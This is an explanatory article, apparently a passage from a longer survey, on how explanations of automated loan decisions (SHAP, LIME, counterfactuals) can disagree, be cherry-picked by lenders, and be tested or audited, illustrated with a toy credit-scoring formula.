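The result then depends on how the distance *d* is defined. If the toy lender adds up the squares of the changes, with income in units of 10,000 euros, the closest successful applicant earns about 37,900 euros, has 0.57 missed payments and has lived at the address for 2.14 years. This applicant scores 8 but could not exist, because missed payments are counted in whole numbers.

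Wachter and colleagues had similar trouble with a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With squared distances, the search suggested an average of 8.4, although such averages normally stop at about 4. The researchers preferred a different distance:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

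MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input *k*, a measure of how much people typically differ on it. This distance favours changing only a few inputs. With it, the student's average stayed at 2.7 and the suggested exam score was 34.9.

For the toy applicant, changing one input at a time gives three counterfactuals: an income of 45,000 euros, no missed payment, or four years at the address. Which is closest depends on how much each input varies among the other applicants. If the typical deviation is 10,000 euros for income and one year for time at the address, the income change has a distance of 1 and the address change a distance of 2. If the deviations are 5,000 euros and four years, the distances are 2 and 0.5, so the address change is closer. If most applicants have no missed payments, the typical deviation for that input is zero, and its distance is undefined because the formula divides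 by zero. The lender must then choose another scale.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, since the closest one is not always the most useful. The applicant in the toy example would benefit from seeing all three, because only one points to a record that might be wrong.

### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They judged disagreement mainly by which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the result.

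The researchers then compared six attribution methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on data about defendants, borrowers, news articles and images. For a neural network that predicted whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high-risk, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much better on images, with an average rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings.

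Some of this disagreement is only apparent. In the toy model, LIME gives income a weight of +4, meaning that more income would raise the score, while SHAP gives it a contribution of −1, meaning that this applicant earns less than average. Both statements are true, but a test that compares signs would record a disagreement. But someone who reads either number as "how much income mattered" will get a different impression from each.

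The data scientists had no agreed way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study, 14 participants said they encountered such disagreements at work. Seven of them relied on personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no solution. Only two suggested measuring how well the explanations matched the model.

More recent studies of lending data have found similar problems. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME rankings across a whole credit-risk model. Eight inputs appeared in both top tens, but in rather different orders, and with so few inputs the correlation between the orders was too weak to distinguish from chance. LIME's top input, whether the applicant owned their home outright, ranked only eleventh in SHAP. A lender could therefore report roughly the same factors with either method but give a different main reason.

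*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) scored the robustness of explanations of a neural network. LIME and SHAP both averaged below 0.50 on a bank dataset and a home-equity credit dataset. The study treats scores below 0.50 as highly unstable, so it left both methods out of its main analysis.

Part of the instability comes from random sampling, so a lender that runs LIME twice on the same applicant may get different numbers. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) first measured this variation. The model used American census data to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. Patel explained its predictions for 120 people, then grouped ages into a few bands and explained the predictions again without retraining the model. With three equally wide bands, for example, the model treated everyone under about 41 as 29.2 years old.

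SHAP's figure for age changed by more than its random variation in all six main tests. LIME's did so in only two, but this is little evidence that LIME is more stable, because it was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when Patel reran it. Depending on the bands, between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in SHAP's figure for age while their predicted class stayed the same.

Patel points out that the method was only partly to blame, since the model was now receiving a different age. The order of the inputs also hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same for the typical person. The result is a better reason to distrust exact figures than rankings. For instance, an applicant who reads that age lowered their score by four points should know that the number may depend on how someone rounded their age.

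Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two disagreeing methods is correct, because each is correct relative to its own assumptions. They want anyone who reports an attribution to state those assumptions, including the comparison used. This is sensible, but explanations can still be wrong. If the toy lender claims that missed payments did not count, the claim is false whatever comparison is used. Researchers have tests for such errors, but an explanation that passes them may be one of several true ones.

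### Equally accurate models with different reasons

So far we have assumed a fixed model, but the lender also chooses the model. Models that are about equally accurate can disagree about a person. This is called predictive multiplicity, and it can be a reason to review a refusal. Even when models agree on a refusal, the reasons for it can differ from model to model.

Researchers call a group of similarly accurate models a *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it relative to a reference model *f₀*. The set contains every model *f* of a given type whose error on test data is at most a small amount ε higher:

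err(f) ≤ err(f₀) + ε

If the reference model is wrong for 10% of people and ε is one percentage point, any model that is wrong for at most 11% belongs to the set. The right value of ε depends on the application.

Suppose the toy lender finds a second formula that predicts repayment just as well as the first:

Second score = income (in units of 10,000 euros) − missed payments + 2 × years at current address

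The refused applicant scores 3.5 − 1 + 4 = 6.5, so the lender still refuses. But the contributions, measured against the average applicant, are now −0.5 for income, −0.5 for the missed payment and −2 for the address. The main reason has changed from the missed payment to the address.

The lender's choice between two equally good formulas also affects whether an error in the file justifies a complaint. If the missed payment was someone else's, correcting the file raises the first score to 9 and reverses the refusal, but it raises the second only to 7.5, so the refusal stands.

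*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this *decision-basis multiplicity*. It warns that different attributions are not conclusive evidence that two models work differently inside. We know the two loan formulas work differently, because we can read them. With complex models, some of the difference in attributions may come from the explanation method.

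*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from real data. Two kinds of model trained on a diabetes dataset agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient. For a typical person in a German credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision.

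*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work showing that similarly accurate models disagree most about people near the decision boundary, and that this disproportionately affects minority groups. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), researchers can list the complete set of such models for some simple types, such as small decision trees, but generally not for others. They can still search the set for a model with a particular property, such as less discrimination. A lender could search in the same way for a model whose explanations are less embarrassing to the lender.

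### When the operator and the applicant want different things

The freedom to choose how an explanation is computed does little harm when everyone wants the same thing. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model was right 94% of the time, but LIME showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. A developer who learns this can fix the data. If another method highlights a different problem, that is useful too.

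Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context, and a loan refusal an adversarial one. They argue as follows:

1. An explanation helps people contest a decision, or gives them good reason to trust it, only if it is true.
2. A complex model generally has no single true reason for its decision, only different summaries of how it behaves.
3. The operator can therefore choose among many defensible explanations by varying the method, its settings, the model or the comparison data.
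4. An operator whose interests conflict with the recipient's will choose an explanation that is hard to challenge, and outsiders cannot show that another was the correct one.

SHAP attributions can depend on the choice of comparison data. In an artificial dataset containing two groups of people, almost all of the attribution for one person moved from one input to the other when that person was compared with everybody instead of with their own group.

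The toy lender could do the same. Suppose it knows its records of missed payments contain many errors and wants to avoid complaints. It compares the applicant with approved applicants and writes that the main reason for the refusal was income. The applicant knows the income figure is correct, so they do not ask to see the file.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the operator's explanations and test the decisions directly. This advice suits a regulator looking for discrimination, because a lender has no reason to choose explanations that reveal it. It is less helpful to an applicant who has only one letter and no access to the model. A list of all three contributions would tell this applicant that missed payments had counted, whichever comparison the lender used. The lender gains most from being free to choose the comparison when it reports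 only the main reason, or when the model has so many inputs that the explanation must omit most of them.

A regulator could also reduce this freedom by fixing the method and the comparison group for all lenders. Such a rule could stop lenders from choosing case by case even if other settings were equally reasonable, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that anyone can find uniquely reasonable ones. Accounting standards similarly settle many questions that companies could reasonably answer in several ways. Lenders could still choose the model.

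Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, though they knew of no research that had tested this in adversarial settings. The toy model suggests that interpretability alone is not enough, because even with a simple formula the lender can choose whether to give income or the missed payment as the main reason. The applicant is protected only if the lender discloses the formula or all the contributions.

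### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

Counterfactuals give operators even more choice. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in the German credit data, using one common type of model. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, set out to define when an operator abuses this choice and to determine whether an auditor could detect the abuse.

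In one example, Bob's model refuses Alice a loan. Bob tells her that she would have got it if she had earned 10,000 more and worked two more years. She would also have got it if she had been a man, with nothing else changed. Bob claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest inputs, so by his own standard he should have given her the second explanation, which changes one input instead of two.

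Their definition generalises this case. An operator has a set of models and explanation methods that together produce possible counterfactuals, which the operator ranks by a rule. A counterfactual is cherry-picked if the operator reports it even though another ranks higher. The definition therefore concerns departures from the operator's own rule, and assumes that the rule is sound and that the operator fixed it before seeing the results.

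An operator can evade this by choosing the rule afterwards, which Hinns and colleagues call *omittance*. They imagine a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of 25,000 euros. The counterfactual with the fewest changes makes her a man who earns 28,000 euros. If the operator instead ranks counterfactuals by overall distance, the top one gives her a permanent job, an income of 26,000 euros and an age of 31, because its distance is 1.025 and the first one's is 1.044. Distance is a reasonable criterion, so an auditor who hears only about the second rule has no reason to object.

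Hinns and colleagues tested how much an auditor could detect with different levels of access. They used census data and DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals partly at random. The operator secretly avoided counterfactuals that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status.

An auditor with all the declared code and settings repeated the operator's procedure. When the operator claimed to rank counterfactuals by distance, the auditor checked ten people and found better counterfactuals than those reported. When the operator claimed to rank by the number of changes, many counterfactuals tied, and the auditor found nothing wrong for the same ten people. The auditor had to check 100 people to find eight for whom the operator had reported a worse counterfactual than the best available.

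**The auditor has only some of the details.** Honest results vary widely depending on the operator's random starting points, which the auditor may not know. Hinns and colleagues made 100 comparisons between a search that could change any input and one that avoided the sensitive inputs. In 25 of them, the restricted search produced counterfactuals with fewer changes on average, so it looked better by that measure. An auditor therefore cannot detect cherry-picking just by looking for low-quality explanations.

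If the auditor has only the explanations, detection is impossible when the operator could have used any model and any method, and almost always infeasible under realistic conditions. The main exception is an operator that claims to use a simple model. Suppose a lender says it uses a weighted sum like the toy formula, but tells one applicant that a higher income alone would have secured approval and another that a lower income alone would have. No single weight for income can make both statements true.

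Even an auditor with full access can show only that the declared procedure produces the reported explanation. The operator may have tried 50 random starting points and declared the one that gave the explanation it preferred. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the starting points, settings and ranking rules in advance, preferably through shared standards for each industry.

Those standards would need a rule for ties between counterfactuals. Each of the toy applicant's three counterfactuals changes one input, so a rule that prefers the fewest changes ranks them equally. A lender could declare that it settles ties in favour of the address. It would then never have to mention the missed payment to this applicant, and by the definition it would not be cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues regard frequent ties as a sign that the ranking rule is inadequate. For the toy model, a regulator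 could require lenders to report every change to a single input that would have reversed the decision. With 100 counterfactuals per person, the regulator would have to decide which ones matter most, perhaps starting with those that involve records the applicant can check.

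## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

A lender can follow its declared procedure exactly and still give a false explanation, because the explanation method may misdescribe the model. Even an honest auditor who can run the lender's model as often as they like may struggle to tell whether an explanation is faithful, because there is no list of a complex model's true reasons to compare it with.

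### Faithfulness and plausibility

A plausible explanation can be false, though people often judge explanations by whether they sound sensible. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) describes a model that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs. LIME indicated that the model was relying on snow in the background. An explanation that highlighted the animals' faces would have looked more sensible, but it would have been wrong about the model.

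Researchers make this mistake too. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of about 300 papers that proposed explanation methods. A third of those papers evaluated their methods anecdotally. Other researchers check whether a method agrees with experts or with other methods. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) calls this circular, because several methods can agree and all be wrong.

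A faithful explanation of a model can also mislead people about the world. Suppose the toy model predicts repayment well, and an explanation correctly states that more years at an address raise the score. Staying put still may not make people repay, since older people might both move less and repay more. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that better predictions and more faithful explanations cannot solve this problem, because neither involves checking whether the model works the way the world does. The lender would need outside evidence, such as an experiment.

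Some benchmarks treat a formula's weights as the correct explanation of every decision. For the toy formula, with its weights of 2, −3 and 1, that would make missed payments the correct main reason for every decision, including the refusal of an applicant with a perfect payment record. Rawal and colleagues add that these benchmarks often compare only the order and signs of the inputs. A model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then has the same correct explanation as one with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, although the second relies less on its first input.

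### Randomising the model

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced a simple test of whether an explanation depends on the model. The auditor explains a decision, replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, and explains the new model's output for the same case. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot have revealed much about what the original model had learned. Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an image produced almost the same picture for both models.

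In the toy model, the auditor might replace the weights 2, −3 and 1 with −1, 0.5 and 4. A missed payment now adds half a point to the score, so a method that still gives missed payments as the main reason for a low score fails the test.

The test can expose a useless method, but passing it does not confirm that an explanation is right. A method that got the sign of every contribution wrong would show the missed payment raising the original applicant's score by three points. It would still pass, because its output changes whenever the weights change.

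### Removing the inputs that supposedly mattered

If the missed payment was the main reason for a refusal, removing it should change the score more than removing anything else. One common test is to change the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and record how much the output changes. Another is to change the lowest-ranked inputs, which should have little effect.

The result depends on what "removing" means. If the auditor sets the toy applicant's missed payments to zero, the score rises to 9 and the lender approves the loan. If the auditor sets them to the average of 0.5, the score rises only to 7.5 and the lender still refuses it. Rawal and colleagues point out that with a suitable choice of changes, the first measure reproduces SHAP or LIME exactly. The auditor would then give that method a perfect mark only because the test makes the same assumptions.

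Removing one input at a time also fails when a decision has two sufficient reasons. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a missed payment or earns less than 40,000 euros. For an applicant with both problems, correcting either one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter.

Another difficulty is that the altered applicants may be unlike anyone the model saw in training. A test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deals with this by training a new model without the removed information. Katakam used it to compare five attribution methods on 45,222 census records, where the model predicted income, and on 30,000 credit card customers, where it predicted default. The procedure was as follows:

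1. Rank the inputs by their average importance according to one method.
2. Replace the top 5% of inputs with their average values, so that they carry no information.
3. Train a new model and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with the top 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%.

A faster fall in accuracy indicates a better ranking. The original models were right 81.5% of the time on income and 77.4% on default. Averaging Katakam's results over the range of removals gives an accuracy of 78.8% to 80.1% for income and 74.9% to 76.7% for default, depending on the method. Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a baseline to the person, did best on income, and LIME did best on default.

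Katakam concludes that all five methods identified comparably important inputs. The methods could equally have produced similar results because the test was weak, since removing inputs according to even the best ranking reduced accuracy by less than three percentage points on average. Comparing these results with those from removing inputs at random would help show which explanation is right. The default data are a particularly poor test because about 78% of the customers did not default, and the original model was no more accurate than predicting that nobody would default.

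Retraining also produces a new model, which may use the data differently from the original. Suppose people who miss payments also tend to move often. Without the payment records, the new model could rely more on years at the address and predict almost as well. The auditor might conclude that missed payments were unimportant, although the original model depended on them. ROAR also uses average importance, so the auditor can learn little from it about whether one applicant's letter is true.

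### Tests with known answers

Auditors can avoid some of these problems by inventing data for which they know the right answer. Katakam created datasets with 5,000 cases and 20 inputs each, sorted the cases into three classes by a known rule, and trained a neural network on them. Only five or six of the inputs affected the class. The rest were noise, so a good explanation should leave them out.

The table shows the results for four methods. The first number in each cell is the average rank correlation with the right answer, where 1 is perfect. The percentage is the share of the attribution that went to noise.

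| Method | Weighted sums | Curves and a few products | Mostly products of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 (7%) | 0.52 (24%) | 0.53 (40%) |
| SHAP | 0.64 (16%) | 0.51 (41%) | 0.47 (50%) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 (25%) | 0.40 (45%) | 0.43 (53%) |
| LIME | 0.70 (17%) | 0.36 (62%) | 0.23 (63%) |

LIME did well when the rule was a weighted sum, the same form as LIME's own explanations, and badly otherwise. In the harder tasks, it did only slightly better than a method that gave every input equal importance, which would have put 70% to 75% of the importance on noise. A lender that tested LIME on something like the toy formula could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

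AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, measures how sensitive the network is to each input and filters out patterns of sensitivity that are weak across the training data. It did best on seven of the nine combinations of task and measure, but it was barely accurate on the two harder tasks.

The benchmark also has a more basic problem, which is that the right answers describe the rule that produced the data, and the network may have learned something else. Katakam leaves out the cases the network got wrong because it may have used noise to reach those answers, but it may have used noise in the other cases too. The network classified all its training data correctly, even though Katakam had deliberately made some of the labels unpredictable, so it must have learned some accidental patterns. An explanation that gives weight to noise may therefore be faithful to the network, and a method that filters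 noise out may score well by leaving out something the network used.

Building the model by hand, as with the toy formula, is safer because the auditor then knows how the model itself works. But people can write down only fairly simple models, and a method that explains those correctly may fail on a neural network.

### Scoring explanations by what they predict

Rawal and colleagues want a test that reveals differences between models that make similar decisions for different reasons. Their method, AXE, needs no list of right answers. It assumes that the inputs an explanation calls important should be good at predicting the model's decision:

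1. Take the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, for example the top one.
2. Find the people in the data who are most similar to the applicant on those inputs alone.
3. Guess that the model treated the applicant as it treated most of these people.
4. Repeat for everyone in the data, each with their own explanation. The score is the share of correct guesses.

Suppose an applicant who earns 35,000 euros is refused, and the letter gives income as the main reason. To test this explanation with AXE, the auditor finds the five people with the closest incomes. If the model refused at least three of them, the auditor guesses that it also refused the applicant, which is correct. AXE uses only real people, so the auditor doesn't need to invent altered applicants.

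Researchers have made explanation tools report acceptable reasons for the decisions of discriminatory models, and Rawal and colleagues tested whether AXE would give such reasons lower scores. They used ten credit risk and crime models that based their decisions on race or gender, so they knew the true reason. AXE scored the true explanation highest in all ten cases. True explanations averaged between 0.955 and 1, and false ones between 0.527 and 0.793. The measure that changes the highest-ranked inputs failed in three cases, and the one that changes the lowest-ranked inputs failed in seven.

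This is a good result on an easy problem. Each model relied on a single input, so that input predicted its decisions almost perfectly. A real lender's model may combine dozens of inputs. The experiment also compared true and false explanations of the same model, so it did not test whether AXE can distinguish models that reach decisions in different ways.

AXE can do so only if the models disagree about someone, because it uses their decisions and not their inner workings. The second loan formula, which gives more weight to years at the address, might approve and refuse exactly the same people as the first. AXE would then give any given explanation the same score for both.

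An input can also predict a decision without having caused it. If most people with missed payments live in one postcode, an explanation that names the postcode could score well even though the formula never uses it. And AXE ignores the direction of an effect, so a letter giving too high an income as the reason for the refusal would score as well as one giving too low an income.

### The impossibility theorem

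A refused applicant who is told how much each factor contributed to the decision will probably want to know whether a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that for flexible models, a large family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, cannot guarantee to answer that question better than random guessing.

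For example, suppose the lender compares the toy applicant with someone who earns 45,000 euros and is otherwise identical. Model A is the toy formula, and Model B differs from it only in how it treats income.

| Income | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 euros (the applicant) | 6 | 6 |
| 40,000 euros | 7 | 5 |
| 45,000 euros (the comparison) | 8 | 8 |

In both models, income accounts for the whole two-point difference, so its contribution is −2. Nobody could tell from that number which model the lender uses, but a pay rise of 5,000 euros raises the score in model A and lowers it in model B.

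The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score in the comparison group, or Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].
- **Linearity:** if a model simply adds up a separate effect for each input, the contribution of each input is the same as if it were the only one.

It also assumes that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the comparison group lies outside the narrow range the question is about. The type of model must also be flexible enough to behave in either of the ways in question near the applicant and to follow any simple pattern of straight segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

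Now suppose an auditor uses only the attribution to decide between two hypotheses, for example that the score rises with income near the applicant (H₀) or that it falls (H₁). *Specificity* is the auditor's lowest chance of choosing H₀ in any model where H₀ is true. *Sensitivity* is the lowest chance of choosing H₁ in any model where H₁ is true. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

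A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both. A rule that is right at least 90% of the time when the score rises can be guaranteed to be right only 10% of the time when it falls.

The proof generalises the example by showing that, for any behaviour near the applicant and any contribution, some model has both. This is because one can adjust the model's scores for people far from the applicant until the sum equals that contribution. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the applicant and have the same contribution.

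The same holds for whether an input matters at all. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the result. In general, a Shapley value close to zero does not imply that an input has no effect.

The theorem is about the worst case, so SHAP could still work well on the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They varied one input at a time to see how the model behaved, then checked whether the attributions predicted that behavior. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and methods based on gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with an input, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

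The theorem does not cover every case. If the model is a weighted sum, like the toy formula, the attributions do reveal how it behaves. Gradients correctly describe the effect of sufficiently small changes. The theorem also does not apply to LIME, though this does not guarantee that LIME works.

The auditor can also ignore attributions and run the model repeatedly. Suppose they want to know whether changing an input by up to δ can move the output by at least ε, and they know that the output never changes faster than a rate L. Testing *n* random values gives

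specificity = 1 and sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

If the fraction 2ε / (Lδ) is 0.1, 22 runs will detect a real effect about 90% of the time. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs the auditor varies together, so the test is impractical for some questions. But a lender needs only one run to find out whether an income of 45,000 euros would have been enough.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a different impossibility result, which applies even to very simple functions if their inputs are correlated. The paper's solution is to attribute the output to groups of inputs. If a lender deducts four points only from people who have both a missed payment and a low income, assigning −4 to the combination is clearer than SHAP's −2 for each, which suggests that either alone would lead to a two-point deduction.

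### Whether an approximation can explain the original

Some critics think that no test could rescue methods like LIME, because they describe the wrong model. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue roughly as follows:

1. The lender decides with a complex model *f* and explains the decision with a simpler model *h* that imitates it.
2. *h* must differ from *f* somewhere, or the lender could use *h* to make the decisions.
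3. The reasons that *h* supplies are therefore consistent with the decision but need not be the reasons that produced it.

Babic and Cohen imagine a law school that uses a neural network to admit students by test score and undergraduate grades. A straight line approximates the network well for applicants with a test score of about 165. For an applicant with a score of 175, the same line gives a minimum grade average of about 3.0, but the network's actual minimum is about 3.4. The school could fit a new line for each applicant, as LIME does, but applicants who compared their letters would find that the school had described its rule in incompatible ways. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design".

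They compare LIME to a court clerk answering a prisoner who asks why the judge refused parole. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison. The prisoner has no diploma, so the clerk gives that as the reason, although the judge may never have considered it.

Unlike the clerk, who only looks for patterns in past decisions, LIME changes the applicant's details and runs the model again. It is as if the clerk could ask the judge to decide the same case with a diploma added to the file. The results are real evidence about what affects the decision, even though LIME then simplifies them.

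Explanations can also differ between people without being insincere. If a lender penalises missed payments only for people who earn less than 40,000 euros, it can truthfully tell one applicant that a missed payment counted and another that it did not. The argument shows that an approximation can mislead, especially if the lender presents it as the actual rule, but it does not show that approximations always mislead.

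Fleisher had already replied to an earlier version of the objection that Babic, Cohen and two colleagues published in 2021. He accepts that *h* computes something different from *f* and approximates it imperfectly, but argues that *h* can still give people significant understanding. Scientists learn a great deal from models they know are false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not interact, yet it helps explain why a gas at constant volume exerts more pressure when heated. This false assumption is useful because it makes the law simple and signals that the interactions hardly matter under ordinary conditions. LIME similarly sets the influence of minor inputs to zero so that people can see which inputs made a difference.

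Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also holds that approximations can provide understanding without being strictly true. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds the condition that people must stay aware of where the explanation departs from the model. This is harder for a loan model than for a gas. Physicists know that the ideal gas law works at low pressure and high temperature, but a refused applicant does not know how far LIME's approximation holds.

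Fleisher concedes that methods often disagree and that successful uses may be rare for now. He also insists that if a lender attributes a refusal to low income, income must have driven the decision. His defence therefore permits a simplified account of how the model works, but not a false reason. This position is reasonable, and it requires the lender to show that its approximation is good enough.

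Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, proposes judging this with a theory of idealisation, on which a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the result. She contrasts the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption.

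Sullivan finds that leading attribution and counterfactual methods often fail this standard. A refusal letter could leave out an input that moved the toy applicant's score by a tenth of a point and still meet the standard, but it could not leave out the missed payment, because the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had not missed it.

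## Checking explanations from outside, by questions and answers

How much an outsider can find out depends mainly on how many decisions they see and whether they can choose the cases. A refused applicant has one letter, and perhaps the letters of a few friends. Campaigners might collect thousands, and a regulator might also send in test applications.

### Why one letter is not enough

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare the operator of a remote system to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour. The bouncer won't admit this, so he blames their white shoes. The people he turns away can see that their shoes are white, but they cannot see whether he turns away everyone in white shoes.

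Software can do the same thing automatically. Suppose the toy lender secretly refuses everyone over 60. A 62-year-old applies with an income of 45,000 euros, no missed payments and one year at the current address, which gives a score of 10. The lender then takes three steps:

1. It refuses the application because of the applicant's age.
2. It looks for a rule that ignores age and would also refuse this applicant, such as "we refuse anyone with less than two years at their address".
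3. It gives that rule as the explanation.

The applicant can check whether the letter describes them correctly and whether the reason fits the decision, and here both checks pass. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that nobody can detect the lie from a single decision and explanation, because some innocent rule always fits them. Half of all possible rules fit, since for every rule that would approve this applicant there is an opposite rule that would refuse them. Most of these rules would look absurd in a letter, but the lender needs only one that sounds reasonable.

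If the model is a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions, the lender can explain a decision to an applicant without revealing that the model uses a forbidden characteristic. The lender deletes each question about that characteristic and keeps the branch that the applicant would have followed. The shortened tree gives the same decision for this applicant as the full tree but contains no question about the characteristic.

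### Pairs of answers that contradict each other

A second applicant can expose the lie. Suppose a 40-year-old with the same income, payment record and time at the address gets the loan. Under the rule in the letter, the lender would have refused both applicants. Le Merrer and Trédan use the term *incoherent pair* for two people who are identical on every permitted input but receive different decisions.

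One such pair proves that something other than the permitted inputs affected the decision. A model that uses a forbidden characteristic always has at least one pair, but an auditor might have to try every possible applicant to find it. An auditor who stops earlier without finding a pair cannot tell whether the lender is honest or the search missed one.

To measure how rare the pairs are, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German credit data with 24 inputs. They treated four inputs as forbidden: employment, sex and marital status (a single input), age, and being a foreigner. They then gave each of 50 people the forbidden characteristics of each of the other 49 in turn. Swapping all four changed the decision in 4.25% of cases on average, while swapping only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

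If a share *p* of swaps changes the decision, the chance of finding no incoherent pair in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Le Merrer and Trédan report that 99% confidence takes 160 pairs for all four characteristics and 2,555 for sex and marital status, but those numbers give 99.9% confidence. For 99%, the formula gives 107 and 1,704. A regulator who can query the model could test that many pairs, but an applicant could not, especially if the lender limits the number of queries per person.

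The search is easier when the discrimination is worse. Suppose a lender approves 50% of younger applicants but only 40% of older applicants whose data is otherwise identical, and being older never helps anyone. Then 10% of pairs will expose the discrimination, because the lender approves the younger applicant and rejects the older one.

A pair is convincing only if the auditor knows all the permitted inputs. If the 40-year-old asked for a smaller loan, or the lender changed its formula between the two applications, the different decisions may have a legitimate explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan mention that researchers found up to 893 features in Facebook's ad-targeting system. No user could find another person who matched them on all of them.

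### An explanation as a region and a rule

Exact matches are rare, so an auditor would like to learn from people who are similar to the applicant. To do this, the auditor must know which people an explanation is supposed to cover. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) therefore defines a local explanation as a pair (*Rₓ*, *gₓ*). *Rₓ* is a region that contains the applicant *x*, and *gₓ* is a simple rule that should make the same decisions as the lender's model *f* within that region.

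For example, the toy lender might write to the original applicant, "We refuse people who earn between 30,000 and 40,000 euros and have missed a payment." The region is everyone who fits this description, and the rule is to refuse them all. Anchors produces explanations of this form. LIME fits the definition less directly, because its rule is a weighted sum and it leaves the region implicit.

The lender's rule is not quite right. Someone who earns 35,000 euros, has missed one payment and has lived at the same address for four years scores 8 and gets the loan. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use three quantities to describe such errors and the regions in which they occur:

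- **Local loss** is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision, or L(x) = Pr[gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ ∈ Rₓ]. If 200 applicants fall within the region and the lender approved 30 of them, the local loss is 15%.
- **Explainability loss** is the share of all applicants whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, or Pr[L(x) ≥ γ]. The auditor chooses γ. If it is 10%, the explanation above counts as bad.
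- **Locality**, written λ, is the share of all applicants who fall within the smallest region that any explanation uses.

The auditor could not use the average local loss to distinguish a lender that gives a few people very inaccurate explanations from one that gives everybody slightly inaccurate ones.

Neither a high nor a low locality is good in itself. If a region contains only the applicant, the rule must be right, but it only repeats the decision. If the rule is still accurate for a region that contains everyone, the lender could use it instead of the model.

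### How the audit works

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg assume that the auditor receives a random sample of cases, each with its decision and explanation. The auditor cannot choose the cases or run the model. This is roughly the position of a campaign group that collects letters, if it is lucky enough to get a representative sample. The audit goes as follows:

1. Choose the threshold γ and split the sample into two groups.
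2. For each person in the first group, find everyone in the second group who falls within the region of that person's explanation.
3. If there are too few of them, set the explanation aside.
4. Otherwise, apply the rule to these people and compare the results with the lender's decisions. If the rule is wrong for more than a share γ of them, count the explanation as bad.
5. Report the share of bad explanations among those tested.

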